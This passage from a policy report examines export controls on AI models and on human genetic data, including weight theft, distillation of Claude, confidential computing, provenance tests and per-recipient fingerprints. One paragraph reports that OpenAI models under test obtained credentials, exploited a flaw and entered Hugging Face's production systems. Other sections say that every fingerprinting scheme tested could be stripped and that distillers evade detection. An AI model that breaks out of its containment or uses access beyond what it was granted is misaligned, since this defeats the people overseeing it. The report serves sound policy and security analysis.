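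China's registration system is the closest of the three to a tracking regime, because it creates a central record of who received what. But the record covers only the first recipient, and for an open-source release the developer cannot name the recipients.

Officials in Washington had less information in June 2026 but more immediate power. They could stop the use of two models worldwide with one letter and restore it with another, because every request passed through Anthropic's service. No government can do this with Kimi K3. The agreement that ended the order also lets American officials see how people misuse the models, which an export register would never show, though they see only what Anthropic notices and reports.

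China's decision not to restrict hosted access suits companies that want foreign customers. It also means they don't need to determine users' nationalities, which Anthropic could not do. However, foreigners can use even a restricted Chinese model for hacking through the developer's service. The Chinese draft mainly concerns who owns and holds the technology, while the June order concerned what foreigners could do with it.

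The Manus case shows that a government can control a company much more easily than it can control knowledge. Chinese officials could undo Manus's sale to Meta even though the headquarters and core staff had already moved to Singapore. But if Manus's engineers had explained their methods to Meta in the meantime, no order could have recovered that knowledge.

### Allies and the demand for open models

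The June order cut off friendly governments and companies along with hostile ones. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Allied countries also lost a tool for finding flaws in their networks.

The American policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the order pushed customers towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised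 customers worldwide to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

These examples show that sellers saw an opportunity, but a count of customers who switched would be stronger evidence. The order also can't be the reason GLM-5.2 and the Rio model existed, since training and releasing a large model takes more than a day or two. At most, it affected when they were released and how their makers advertised them.

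Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of that among its top models in 2026. Most of this change must have come before June 2026, and low prices could account for much of it. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. A large bank with a long contract for one American model would not appear in the figures.

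The two analysts also point out that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born. The order locked out only some of them, because American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, wherever they were born. It still covered enough of Anthropic's employees that Lutnick exempted them in the first relaxation.

In the short run, the order probably changed governments' plans more than customers' habits. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Qwen. The shutdown gave other governments a reason to choose weights they can keep running regardless of what the United States or China decides.

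Users of a leading open-weight model would still depend on its developer for the next version. Under the Chinese draft, the developer would need a licence before each new release. Officials now promise to grant it at once, but they could later delay or refuse it.

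## Can AI models be kept in place or traced after copying?

The developer of a closed model controls which machines hold the weights and who can log in to them, so it can take precautions against unauthorised copying. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Tracking the model after that requires recognising its copies, wherever they are and however users have modified them.

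### How closed models get out

Hackers can steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's network or by stealing the password of someone who can read them. Many employees could copy the weights without breaking in, because they use them in their daily work. A developer with customers abroad may also keep copies in foreign data centres, where local technicians, and perhaps the local government, can get to the machines. Another company can also imitate a model through distillation, which uses the model's answers to train a new one and doesn't require a copy of the weights.

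Approved recipients have leaked weights too. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. The leak suggests that a developer who gives out a few hundred copies depends on the least careful recipient to keep the weights from spreading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is consistent with this case because no intruder stole them.

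### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but the theft did not involve model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

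The department does not say when Google discovered the copying. But in December 2023, about 19 months after the uploads began, Ding was still able to download the files to a personal computer. He resigned less than two weeks later, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would do so, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing them.

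Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding still kept Google's files for a year and a half. Model weights are much harder to take than documents because they are so much larger. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, and Kimi K3 is some 250,000 times larger. A limit on outgoing data could therefore stop someone from taking a large model, even if it was too high to catch Ding.

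### Copying through the answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, its family of models, without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
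|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure; timing fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A single question from such an account looks innocent. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical questions on a few subjects, in some cases at coordinated times and with shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

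A much larger campaign followed between May and July 2026, with over 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. ThePrint reports that Anthropic's count in September was seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi.

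These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and it argued in February that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Its evidence for who was behind the accounts sounds specific, but outsiders cannot check the account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the developers' models learned from them.

Distillers, who train their own models on another model's output, most want the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the second scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered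 the score by almost nine points. Without a score from before the training, nobody can tell how much of the 71.8 per cent came from Claude.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that the defences it had in place by October 2026 cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company restricts access to its models' reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it and makes repeated attempts more expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started, and that its blocking software wrongly flags fewer than one case in a thousand.

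Cutting 90 per cent of the exchanges in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million, almost as many as in all three February campaigns together. Cutting 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. Distillers can also switch to a competitor's model with weaker defences. Developers have a reason to leave their defences weak, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

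### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, sorts defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
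| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels soon entered company policy. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind uses them to specify how well it should protect models with particular abilities. Anthropic announced a stricter security standard in May 2025, with more than 100 measures. One requires a second person to approve access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about five months to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3.

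Anthropic designed that standard to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not insiders or the most sophisticated state operations. It roughly matches RAND's third level. Stopping a foreign intelligence service, the thief that governments worry about most, would require the fourth or fifth level.

An accident in July 2026 suggests that leading developers still had trouble with more basic precautions. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the company's poor isolation of the test and reject the popular claim that the models went rogue. Nobody stole weights from OpenAI, but a barrier that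 fails to contain a program may also fail to stop an intruder. Outsiders learned of the failure only after the models had entered another company's systems.

### Locking the weights to approved chips

A developer can store weights in encrypted form, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and a thief or a dishonest administrator can copy them at that moment. Some recent processors and AI chips offer a protected area of memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. This technique is called confidential computing, and it would let a developer send weights to a foreign data centre as follows:

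1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the data centre and keeps the key.
2. The chip sends the developer a signed statement of which chip it is and what software it is running. Engineers call this attestation. The chip signs with a secret that its manufacturer built in.
3. The developer checks the signature and confirms that the chip and the software are on its approved list.
4. If they are, it sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that chip can read.
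5. The chip decrypts the weights internally and sends out only the model's answers.

If a model is encrypted, someone who copied the hard drive could not use the file without the key. The developer could also set the key to expire and refuse to renew it, which would stop a copy abroad from working. Location checks on chips could in principle also tie the key to a place. American export rules already treat an encrypted file as harmless without its key, so this approach fits existing law well.

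The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. A foreign government with a data centre on its territory could do the same. Manufacturers can improve the chips, but Gomes, who favours this kind of protection, acknowledges that older hardware without it will remain in use for some time.

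Protected hardware can help prevent copying of a model's weights but not distillation, although Gomes lists it as a defence against both. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which the chip has to output.

### Downloads and descendants

Developers of open-weight models don't try to keep the files in place, so tracing starts with the platforms where people download them. Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model, based on requests for certain files. This count doesn't show how many people use the model, because a company may download it once for ten thousand employees and an automated test may download it every night.

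Developers can also "gate" a model by requiring users to log in and share their username and email address before they download it. Meta has done this with its Llama models. The developer then has a list of names, though an email address proves little about who someone is or which country they are in.

The most complete study of the downloads is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It found that American companies' share of downloads had fallen, while the shares of Chinese companies and of developers unaffiliated with a company had risen. In the last year of the data, Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads and American ones for about 16 per cent. It also describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt other people's models and publish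 the result. The original developer's count excludes downloads of compressed versions from these intermediaries.

Hugging Face's figures do not include copies downloaded elsewhere. China blocks the site, so Chinese users turn to websites that mirror its files or to Alibaba's platform, ModelScope. File-sharing networks have no central count of downloads, and China's registration of open-source releases does not cover later downloads.

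Developers also make new models from existing ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using what uploaders had written about each model's parent. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 models from its Qwen series.

Laufer and colleagues found that licences in the trees tend to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's licence. Model descriptions also become shorter and rely more on templates. A condition such as "do not send this model to a listed company" would probably be lost too, because each new uploader would have to repeat it.

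The trees also depend on uploaders honestly naming the parent model. An uploader who wants credit for a new model, or who copied a stolen one, can leave the parent's name out. An investigator then has to identify the parent from the model itself.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

The most reliable provenance tests compare the weights of two models. They work because developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive. The traces are especially clear in the arrangement of the model's neurons, the small units that each perform part of the calculation. Two models trained separately have different arrangements even if they were trained on the same data, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's arrangement.

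*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test:

1. The investigator lines up the neurons of the two models in their existing order and calculates how similar they are.
2. A program puts one model's neurons into a random order and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times, for example 99.
3. The investigator ranks the original score among the 99 others. If the models are unrelated, the original order is no better than a random one, so it comes top only about once in 100 tests.

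The false-alarm rate is therefore known in advance, and the investigator can lower it with more shuffles or a more refined calculation. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked after one of the models had been trained further for a long time.

Someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat this version. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches neurons by how they react to the same input instead of by their position. It can also find parts of one model inside another. For example, it identified which parts of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 the company had reused in a smaller model. With this test, the false-alarm rate is no longer mathematically guaranteed, though it held up in their experiments.

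Investigators often cannot get the weights of a suspected copy because it runs behind a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected copy, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often their next words agree. If the suspected copy agrees with the supposed parent much more often than with the unrelated models, the tester concludes that it descends from that parent. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct.

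In a search of a whole platform, a larger share of the flagged models would be false matches if few models there were descendants. Suppose half the models in a trial are descendants, the test finds 85 per cent of them, and 92.5 per cent of the models it flags are descendants. It then wrongly flags about 7 per cent of the unrelated models. Among 1,000 models of which only 10 are descendants, it would correctly flag 8 or 9 and wrongly flag nearly 70. The method is more useful for checking a model that investigators already suspect. The largest models in the trials had only 4 billion weights, about one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

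A developer who has kept its training records can do much better. Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how well a suspect model predicted the parent model's training texts, and checked whether this followed the order in which the parent was trained on them. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six matched so strongly that the result would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. The method needs the suspect model's word probabilities as well as its answers, and many hosted services do not provide the probabilities.

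Comparing weights would not reveal distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. A distilled model starts from random weights or from those of a different model, so its weights need not resemble those of the model that supplied the answers. The two models may well give similar answers, but this would not prove distillation, because both could have learned from the same public websites.

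Even a good test is of little use if nobody accepts the result. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. It concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself. No court or neutral laboratory was responsible for settling the dispute, even though both companies were in the same country.

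### A different mark for each recipient

A provenance test can show that a leaked file is a copy of a particular model, but not who leaked it. For that, the developer needs to give each recipient a slightly different copy. One common method works like this:

1. The developer invents secret questions, each with an unusual answer that no other model is likely to give.
2. It trains each recipient's copy briefly on its own set of questions and answers, and records who received which set.
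3. When a suspicious copy appears, the developer asks it the secret questions from every set.
4. The set that gets the planted answers identifies the recipient.

If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of giving each planted answer, and the answers were independent, it would give ten of them by accident once in 10²⁰ tries. False accusations would more likely come from a stolen list of questions or a badly kept register.

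Nasery and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 such pairs in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without making it noticeably worse at other tasks. That is enough to give more than 2,000 recipients ten pairs each. The pairs also survived ordinary fine-tuning, so a recipient who innocently adapted the model would still be identifiable.

Marks do much less well against someone who is trying to remove them. In a later paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other researchers defeated all ten of the recent marking schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful, including schemes that had passed tests with fine-tuning and merging. Marks are therefore good evidence against a careless employee or customer, but poor protection against an intelligence service that expects them.

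Open-weight models cannot easily carry individual marks, because everyone downloads the same file. A platform could mark each downloader's file differently, but users could then no longer use a published hash to check their copy for tampering. Mirrors would also spread one downloader's marked copy to thousands of others, and the mark would point to the person who supplied the mirror.

### Where controls can still work

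Khawam argues that once a model's weights are public, export controls depend on chokepoints that many users have to pass through, such as a platform or a supplier. Several chokepoints are possible, and they differ in how many users they would reach.

Release is the last point at which one decision can cover every copy of a model. A government could require permission before publication, as the Chinese draft in effect does. An American version would face the free-speech objections to licensing and would not affect models that foreign developers publish.

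After a model is published, the companies that run models for others are probably the best remaining place to apply controls. Few users own machines that can run Kimi K3, and the companies that sell access to it are easy to find. A government could require those on its territory to check their customers or refuse certain requests. This works better for the largest models than for small ones, which people can run on a laptop. Controls could also apply to chips, because the largest models need hardware that few users own.

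Governments can also target buyers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the American response to Chinese models as a mix of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for domestic competitors. A purchasing ban affects what officials use and may influence their contractors, but it has no effect on hackers.

Removing a model from hosting platforms does little to stop its spread once it has been popular for more than a few hours, because people who have saved it can upload it elsewhere under a new name. Removal would work better for a leaked closed model if the developer noticed the leak at once and the first copy appeared on a site that responds to complaints.

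### Naming the copier does not bring back the copy

A leak in January 2024 shows that a developer can identify a copied model and its source without regaining control of it. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, which performed suspiciously well. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. In his public response, Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Users kept downloading Miqu and merged it with other models.

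Attribution can still have consequences for the people involved. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a business that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions might discourage other investors from backing someone with stolen files, but they cannot remove what anyone in China learned from Google's designs.

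Distillation has had fewer consequences so far, although Anthropic names the companies it holds responsible. Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not responded to the allegations by putting any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Even if it did, the models trained on Claude's answers would remain in use, and some are open-weight models that anyone can download.

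Gomes makes a similar point about watermarks, which cannot prevent misuse but make it harder for misusers to stay anonymous. The prospect of being named may be enough to deter a customer with a reputation and a contract. But if a state agency keeps a stolen model on its own machines, nobody outside the agency can test it, so the developer may never be able to attribute the copy.

A developer can remotely disable a copy of a model only if it sent the weights encrypted, to chips that need a renewable key from the developer to run them. Once someone extracts the unencrypted weights from a chip, the developer can no longer disable that copy by refusing to renew the key.

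## How do states restrict exports of human genetic data?

The United States restricts who may receive Americans' genetic data, mainly by naming six countries whose access is limited. China requires permission or notice before its citizens' genetic data goes to any foreign party. The European Union treats genetic data as personal data, so exporters must make sure that people's privacy stays protected abroad. All three systems depend on hospitals, universities and companies to recognise when the law applies to them.

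### The US Data Security Program

The main American rule is the Department of Justice's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025. Its six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", who include companies headquartered in one of the six countries, companies at least half owned by such countries or other covered persons, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six or work for a covered company. The Attorney General can add others by name.

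Indirect ownership also counts. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, a person in China owns half of a company whose two subsidiaries hold 20 and 30 per cent of another firm. That firm is a covered person, but a university dealing with it might never find out about the ownership link.

Citizenship matters less here than under the deemed-export rule. A Chinese citizen in Boston counts as a US person, and a Russian who lives in Spain is usually not covered. A visiting scientist who normally lives in Shanghai can therefore work with American genomes while in the United States but loses access on leaving, according to guidance from WashU (2025), a university in St Louis. Inviting someone to the United States just to give them the data is illegal.

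The rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 US persons, or to epigenomic, proteomic or transcriptomic data on more than 1,000 people. The count includes all data that one American party has shared with the same foreign party in the past 12 months, so sending a dataset in monthly batches does not avoid the threshold. For ordinary health records, the threshold is 10,000 people.

The Department of Justice's rules apply even if names are replaced with codes or the data is anonymised or encrypted. Commerce Department rules, by contrast, treat a properly encrypted file as harmless without its key. In another of the Department of Justice's examples, a cloud company that stores a clinic's encrypted genomes breaks the rules by employing technicians in a country of concern who can access the files but not read them.

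The rule regulates commercial dealings rather than the files themselves. It covers "data brokerage" (selling data, licensing it or something similar) and agreements with suppliers, employees and investors. For most kinds of data, an American company may still make these agreements with a covered person if it meets government security requirements. The rule prohibits all four kinds of dealing for bulk genomic and other 'omic data. It also prohibits them for blood, tissue and other samples that could yield bulk data, unless the recipient will use the samples only for medical care. Without this provision, a laboratory could ship 150 tubes of blood abroad for sequencing.

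### What a university may do with 150 genomes

Suppose an American university has the unpublished genomes of 150 American volunteers, which it collected with private money.

| Arrangement with a laboratory abroad | Result under the Data Security Program |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai laboratory writes a joint paper with the university, and neither pays the other | Allowed |
| A Shanghai laboratory gives the university a grant in return for the data | Prohibited |
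| The university pays a Shanghai laboratory to analyse the genomes | Prohibited |
| A Shanghai laboratory buys 90 of the genomes and no more that year | Allowed |
| A Munich laboratory buys a licence to use the data | Allowed if the contract forbids passing the data on commercially to a country of concern or covered person |
| A Munich laboratory, 60 per cent Chinese-owned, buys the same licence | Prohibited |
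| The university pays an independent Munich laboratory to analyse the genomes | Allowed, with no such clause |

In a Department of Justice example, two researchers exchange bulk data for months while they write an article together. The department considers this lawful because nobody sells or licenses anything. But a Shanghai laboratory would get the same 150 genomes whether or not it paid for them, so distinguishing commercial from unpaid exchanges protects academic research better than it protects the data. An intelligence service could exploit this by having a scientist propose a collaboration.

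If a federal grant covered the work, the university could pay the Shanghai laboratory without breaking this rule, because the department leaves such projects to the agencies that fund them. The rule also exempts clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and coded data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug. An American company may submit that data through an agent in China if Chinese law requires one, but it may not hire a Chinese firm just to organise the files.

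### After the first transfer

If the Munich laboratory breaks its promise not to pass the data on, the university must report the breach within 14 days of learning of it or suspecting it. The Department of Justice expected 300 to 450 such reports a year across all kinds of data. The rule on onward transfers requires a contract clause and a report but no inspection of the laboratory, so the university may never learn of a breach.

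The rule also does not require the clause when the foreign company is a supplier. The department describes an American DNA-testing company that stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company, which then hires people in China to manage the database. Unless the American company arranged this or meant to evade the ban, nobody has broken the rule, even though the genomes are now accessible to people the American company could not have hired directly.

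Companies that make restricted agreements must log their data flows, commission an independent audit every year and keep the records for ten years. These duties rarely apply to genomic data, because most agreements that give covered persons access to it in bulk are prohibited rather than restricted. Officials may learn more from the requirement that anyone who turns down an offer for prohibited data brokerage report the would-be buyer within 14 days.

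The maximum civil penalty under the 2025 rule is the greater of $368,136 and twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A cable operator that unknowingly carries the data is not liable, because it cannot be expected to know what the traffic contains.

### A rule with little enforcement

For the first three months of its Data Security Program, the Department of Justice gave civil enforcement low priority if companies were trying in good faith to comply. That period ended on 8 July 2025, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). In *Closing the Front Door*, Licata (2026) called the programme largely inert and urged the department to bring its first civil cases, which implies that it had brought none by August 2026.

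Licata helped run the programme and wants Congress to fund it, but the budget figures support the complaint. The administration requested no money for the programme in 2027, although the department had estimated it needed about $15 million a year. Congress has authorised ten times that estimate for the Treasury's controls on American investment abroad.

The scarcity of prosecutions would matter less if companies complied anyway, and Licata reports that many are spending heavily to do so. But there are signs that sales continue. In disclosures to California covering 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, parties tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of those sales may have taken place before the rule took effect or fallen below its thresholds, and the disclosures do not show that any involved genomes. Investigators could use the disclosures to identify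 which brokers to examine first.

Licata would enforce the ban on genomic data first, because relatively few companies hold such data and they have experienced compliance staff. Leads would come from whistleblowers, private lawsuits and other agencies. The plan is realistic for a small office, but it would mostly catch transfers that an insider or another agency already knew about.

### NIH and the universities

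The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, keeps much of its sensitive data in repositories that scientists must apply to use. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) closed these repositories to institutions in the six countries. The ban took effect on 4 April 2025 and ended ongoing projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The repositories cover subjects from Alzheimer's disease to adolescent brain development, and include a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily.

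Scientists warned the Department of Justice that its rule would cut foreign colleagues off from NIH-funded datasets. The department called these concerns unsupported, partly because the rule exempted the government's own databases. The rule did exempt them, but NIH closed its repositories four days before the rule took effect.

In September 2025, NIH (2025) also restricted the sharing of human samples that researchers collect, store or use with its funding. The University of Hawaii lists exceptions for when a patient asks for a test or treatment, and for compelling circumstances when nobody elsewhere has the necessary skills or equipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that institutions using an exception must record what material they shared and how much, and show NIH the record on request. The University of Iowa's *NIH Biospecimens Security Policy* extends the restrictions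 to partner institutions through their contracts. These arrangements come closer to tracking than the Department of Justice's rule, because each holder passes on the conditions and records any exceptions.

Universities have been slow to apply the Data Security Program's rules. UCLA announced a review process for data sharing on 23 October 2026, about 18 months after the program began. Its administrators told staff that the rules prohibit sharing sensitive data and samples with people or organisations associated with the six countries. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that more than a dozen other universities have also complied with the restrictions.

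That summary is broader than the Department of Justice's rule, which allows an unpaid joint paper and does not cover most Chinese citizens living elsewhere. A cautious university may follow the summary anyway because it is simpler. In August the Pentagon had ordered UCLA and 29 other institutions to review their foreign partnerships, and they could lose federal research money for keeping those it considered problematic. A researcher in Los Angeles might therefore drop a lawful project with a colleague in Shanghai.

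### China's approval system

China's rules apply to every foreign country and, for most purposes, have no minimum number of people. Under regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2019, foreign organisations and the companies they control may not collect or store Chinese people's genetic material in China, or send it abroad. They have to work with a Chinese partner, and the procedure depends on the project:

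- Joint research with a foreign party generally needs approval in advance.
- A clinical trial meant to get a drug approved in China needs only a filing, provided no samples leave the country.
- A Chinese institution that wants to send samples abroad needs approval and a certificate to show customs.
- Before it gives genetic information to a foreign party, it must notify the authorities and deposit a backup copy.
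- If the information could affect public health, national security or the public interest, it must also pass a security review.

Detailed rules in force since July 2023 require this security review for data on the genomes or exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) of more than 500 people. Data on important family lines or people from particular regions needs a review regardless of the number of people. A Chinese hospital sharing 150 ordinary genomes with a Munich laboratory for a joint paper would probably avoid the security review. It would still need approval for the research and have to deposit the backup, whereas an American university could send the same number to Munich without notifying anyone.

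The backup copy that Chinese officials keep of shared data is the most useful feature for a tracking regime. If a suspicious dataset turned up abroad, they could in principle compare it with their copy and see which institution had shared it, whereas American officials have no such collection.

China has relaxed some of its rules since 2023. That year's rules excluded clinical records, medical images and data on proteins and metabolism from the definition of genetic information. In 2024 the health ministry took over supervision from the science ministry, and the government began letting foreign-owned companies work on genetic diagnosis and gene therapy in a few free-trade zones. But other laws still apply, and an exporter generally needs a separate government assessment to send sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. The draft export catalogue of October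 2026 concerns biomedical know-how rather than patients' data.

China has also punished violators. In 2018 the science ministry published six decisions from the previous few years. In one case, the genomics company BGI and a Shanghai hospital had worked with Oxford University without permission, and BGI had sent some of the genetic information abroad over the internet. In another, a subsidiary of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec had exported 5,165 samples of human serum labelled as dog plasma. Customs officers could have tested the serum, but they had no shipment to inspect when BGI sent its data online.

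China's regulations hinder research. The China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of more than half a million people that Oxford University runs with Chinese partners, tells outside scientists that the regulations limit its sharing of genetic data, and offers them access through collaboration with its own researchers. The US Department of Justice describes China's controls as far more onerous than its own. The department made this comparison while defending its rule, but it is fair for exports to most countries.

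### Europe and India

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no minimum number of genomes, so it can apply to a single one. A Munich hospital may send genetic data freely to a country whose privacy law the European Commission considers adequate. To send 150 genomes to an American university, the hospital would normally need a contract with standard clauses approved by the Commission, and it would have to check that American law did not undermine them.

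GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but a whole genome is hard to make anonymous. The status of coded data is less clear, because the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that it might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The American rule applies whether or not the data is anonymous.

Regulators can use GDPR to keep data from rival states, although it was not designed for that purpose. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. The case did not involve genetic data, but it shows that a privacy regulator can treat remote access as a transfer and punish it, even when the data is stored outside the country where it is accessed.

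Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, researchers will apply for a permit and analyse health records inside a secure computer system, from which they may download only results that don't identify anyone. This resembles hosted access to an AI model. Most of these provisions will apply from 2029, and those for genomic data from 2031. EU countries may add stricter conditions for genetic data.

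India relies more on approving research projects than on restricting the data itself. A government committee reviews health research with foreign partners. India's 2023 data protection act, which it is phasing in until 2027, allows personal data to go abroad unless the government has restricted the destination country. This approach is closer to the American list of countries than to China's system, although the act covers personal data in general and has no special threshold for genomes.

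### Controlling companies and machines instead

A government that cannot track genetic data may find it easier to restrict the companies that produce it, because companies can be located and sequencing machines have to pass through customs.

Companies can also collect genetic data directly from individuals, which the Data Security Program probably does not cover. The program's definition of data brokerage excludes this kind of collection, and a customer who mails a saliva sample to China sends only one genome, while the program's threshold is more than 100. Reuters reported in 2021 that more than eight million women had taken BGI's prenatal test, which the company sold in dozens of countries. BGI said it had never given data from the test to Chinese authorities for national security purposes.

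On 29 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security put BGI Group, BGI Genomics and the sequencer maker MGI Tech on a list of companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. Customs officers now treat the companies' goods as banned unless the importer proves they were made without forced labour. The department also accused the companies of helping the regional government use genetic data to monitor ethnic minorities, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). The listing stops most of the companies' new machines from reaching American laboratories, but it does not recall machines already there or regulate the data they produce.

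The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, restricts federal spending on listed biotechnology companies. Once its provisions apply, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from these companies, or hire contractors that use them for government work. Earlier drafts named BGI, MGI and WuXi AppTec. The final version names no company but draws partly on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A private hospital with no federal contract or grant could still use a listed supplier.

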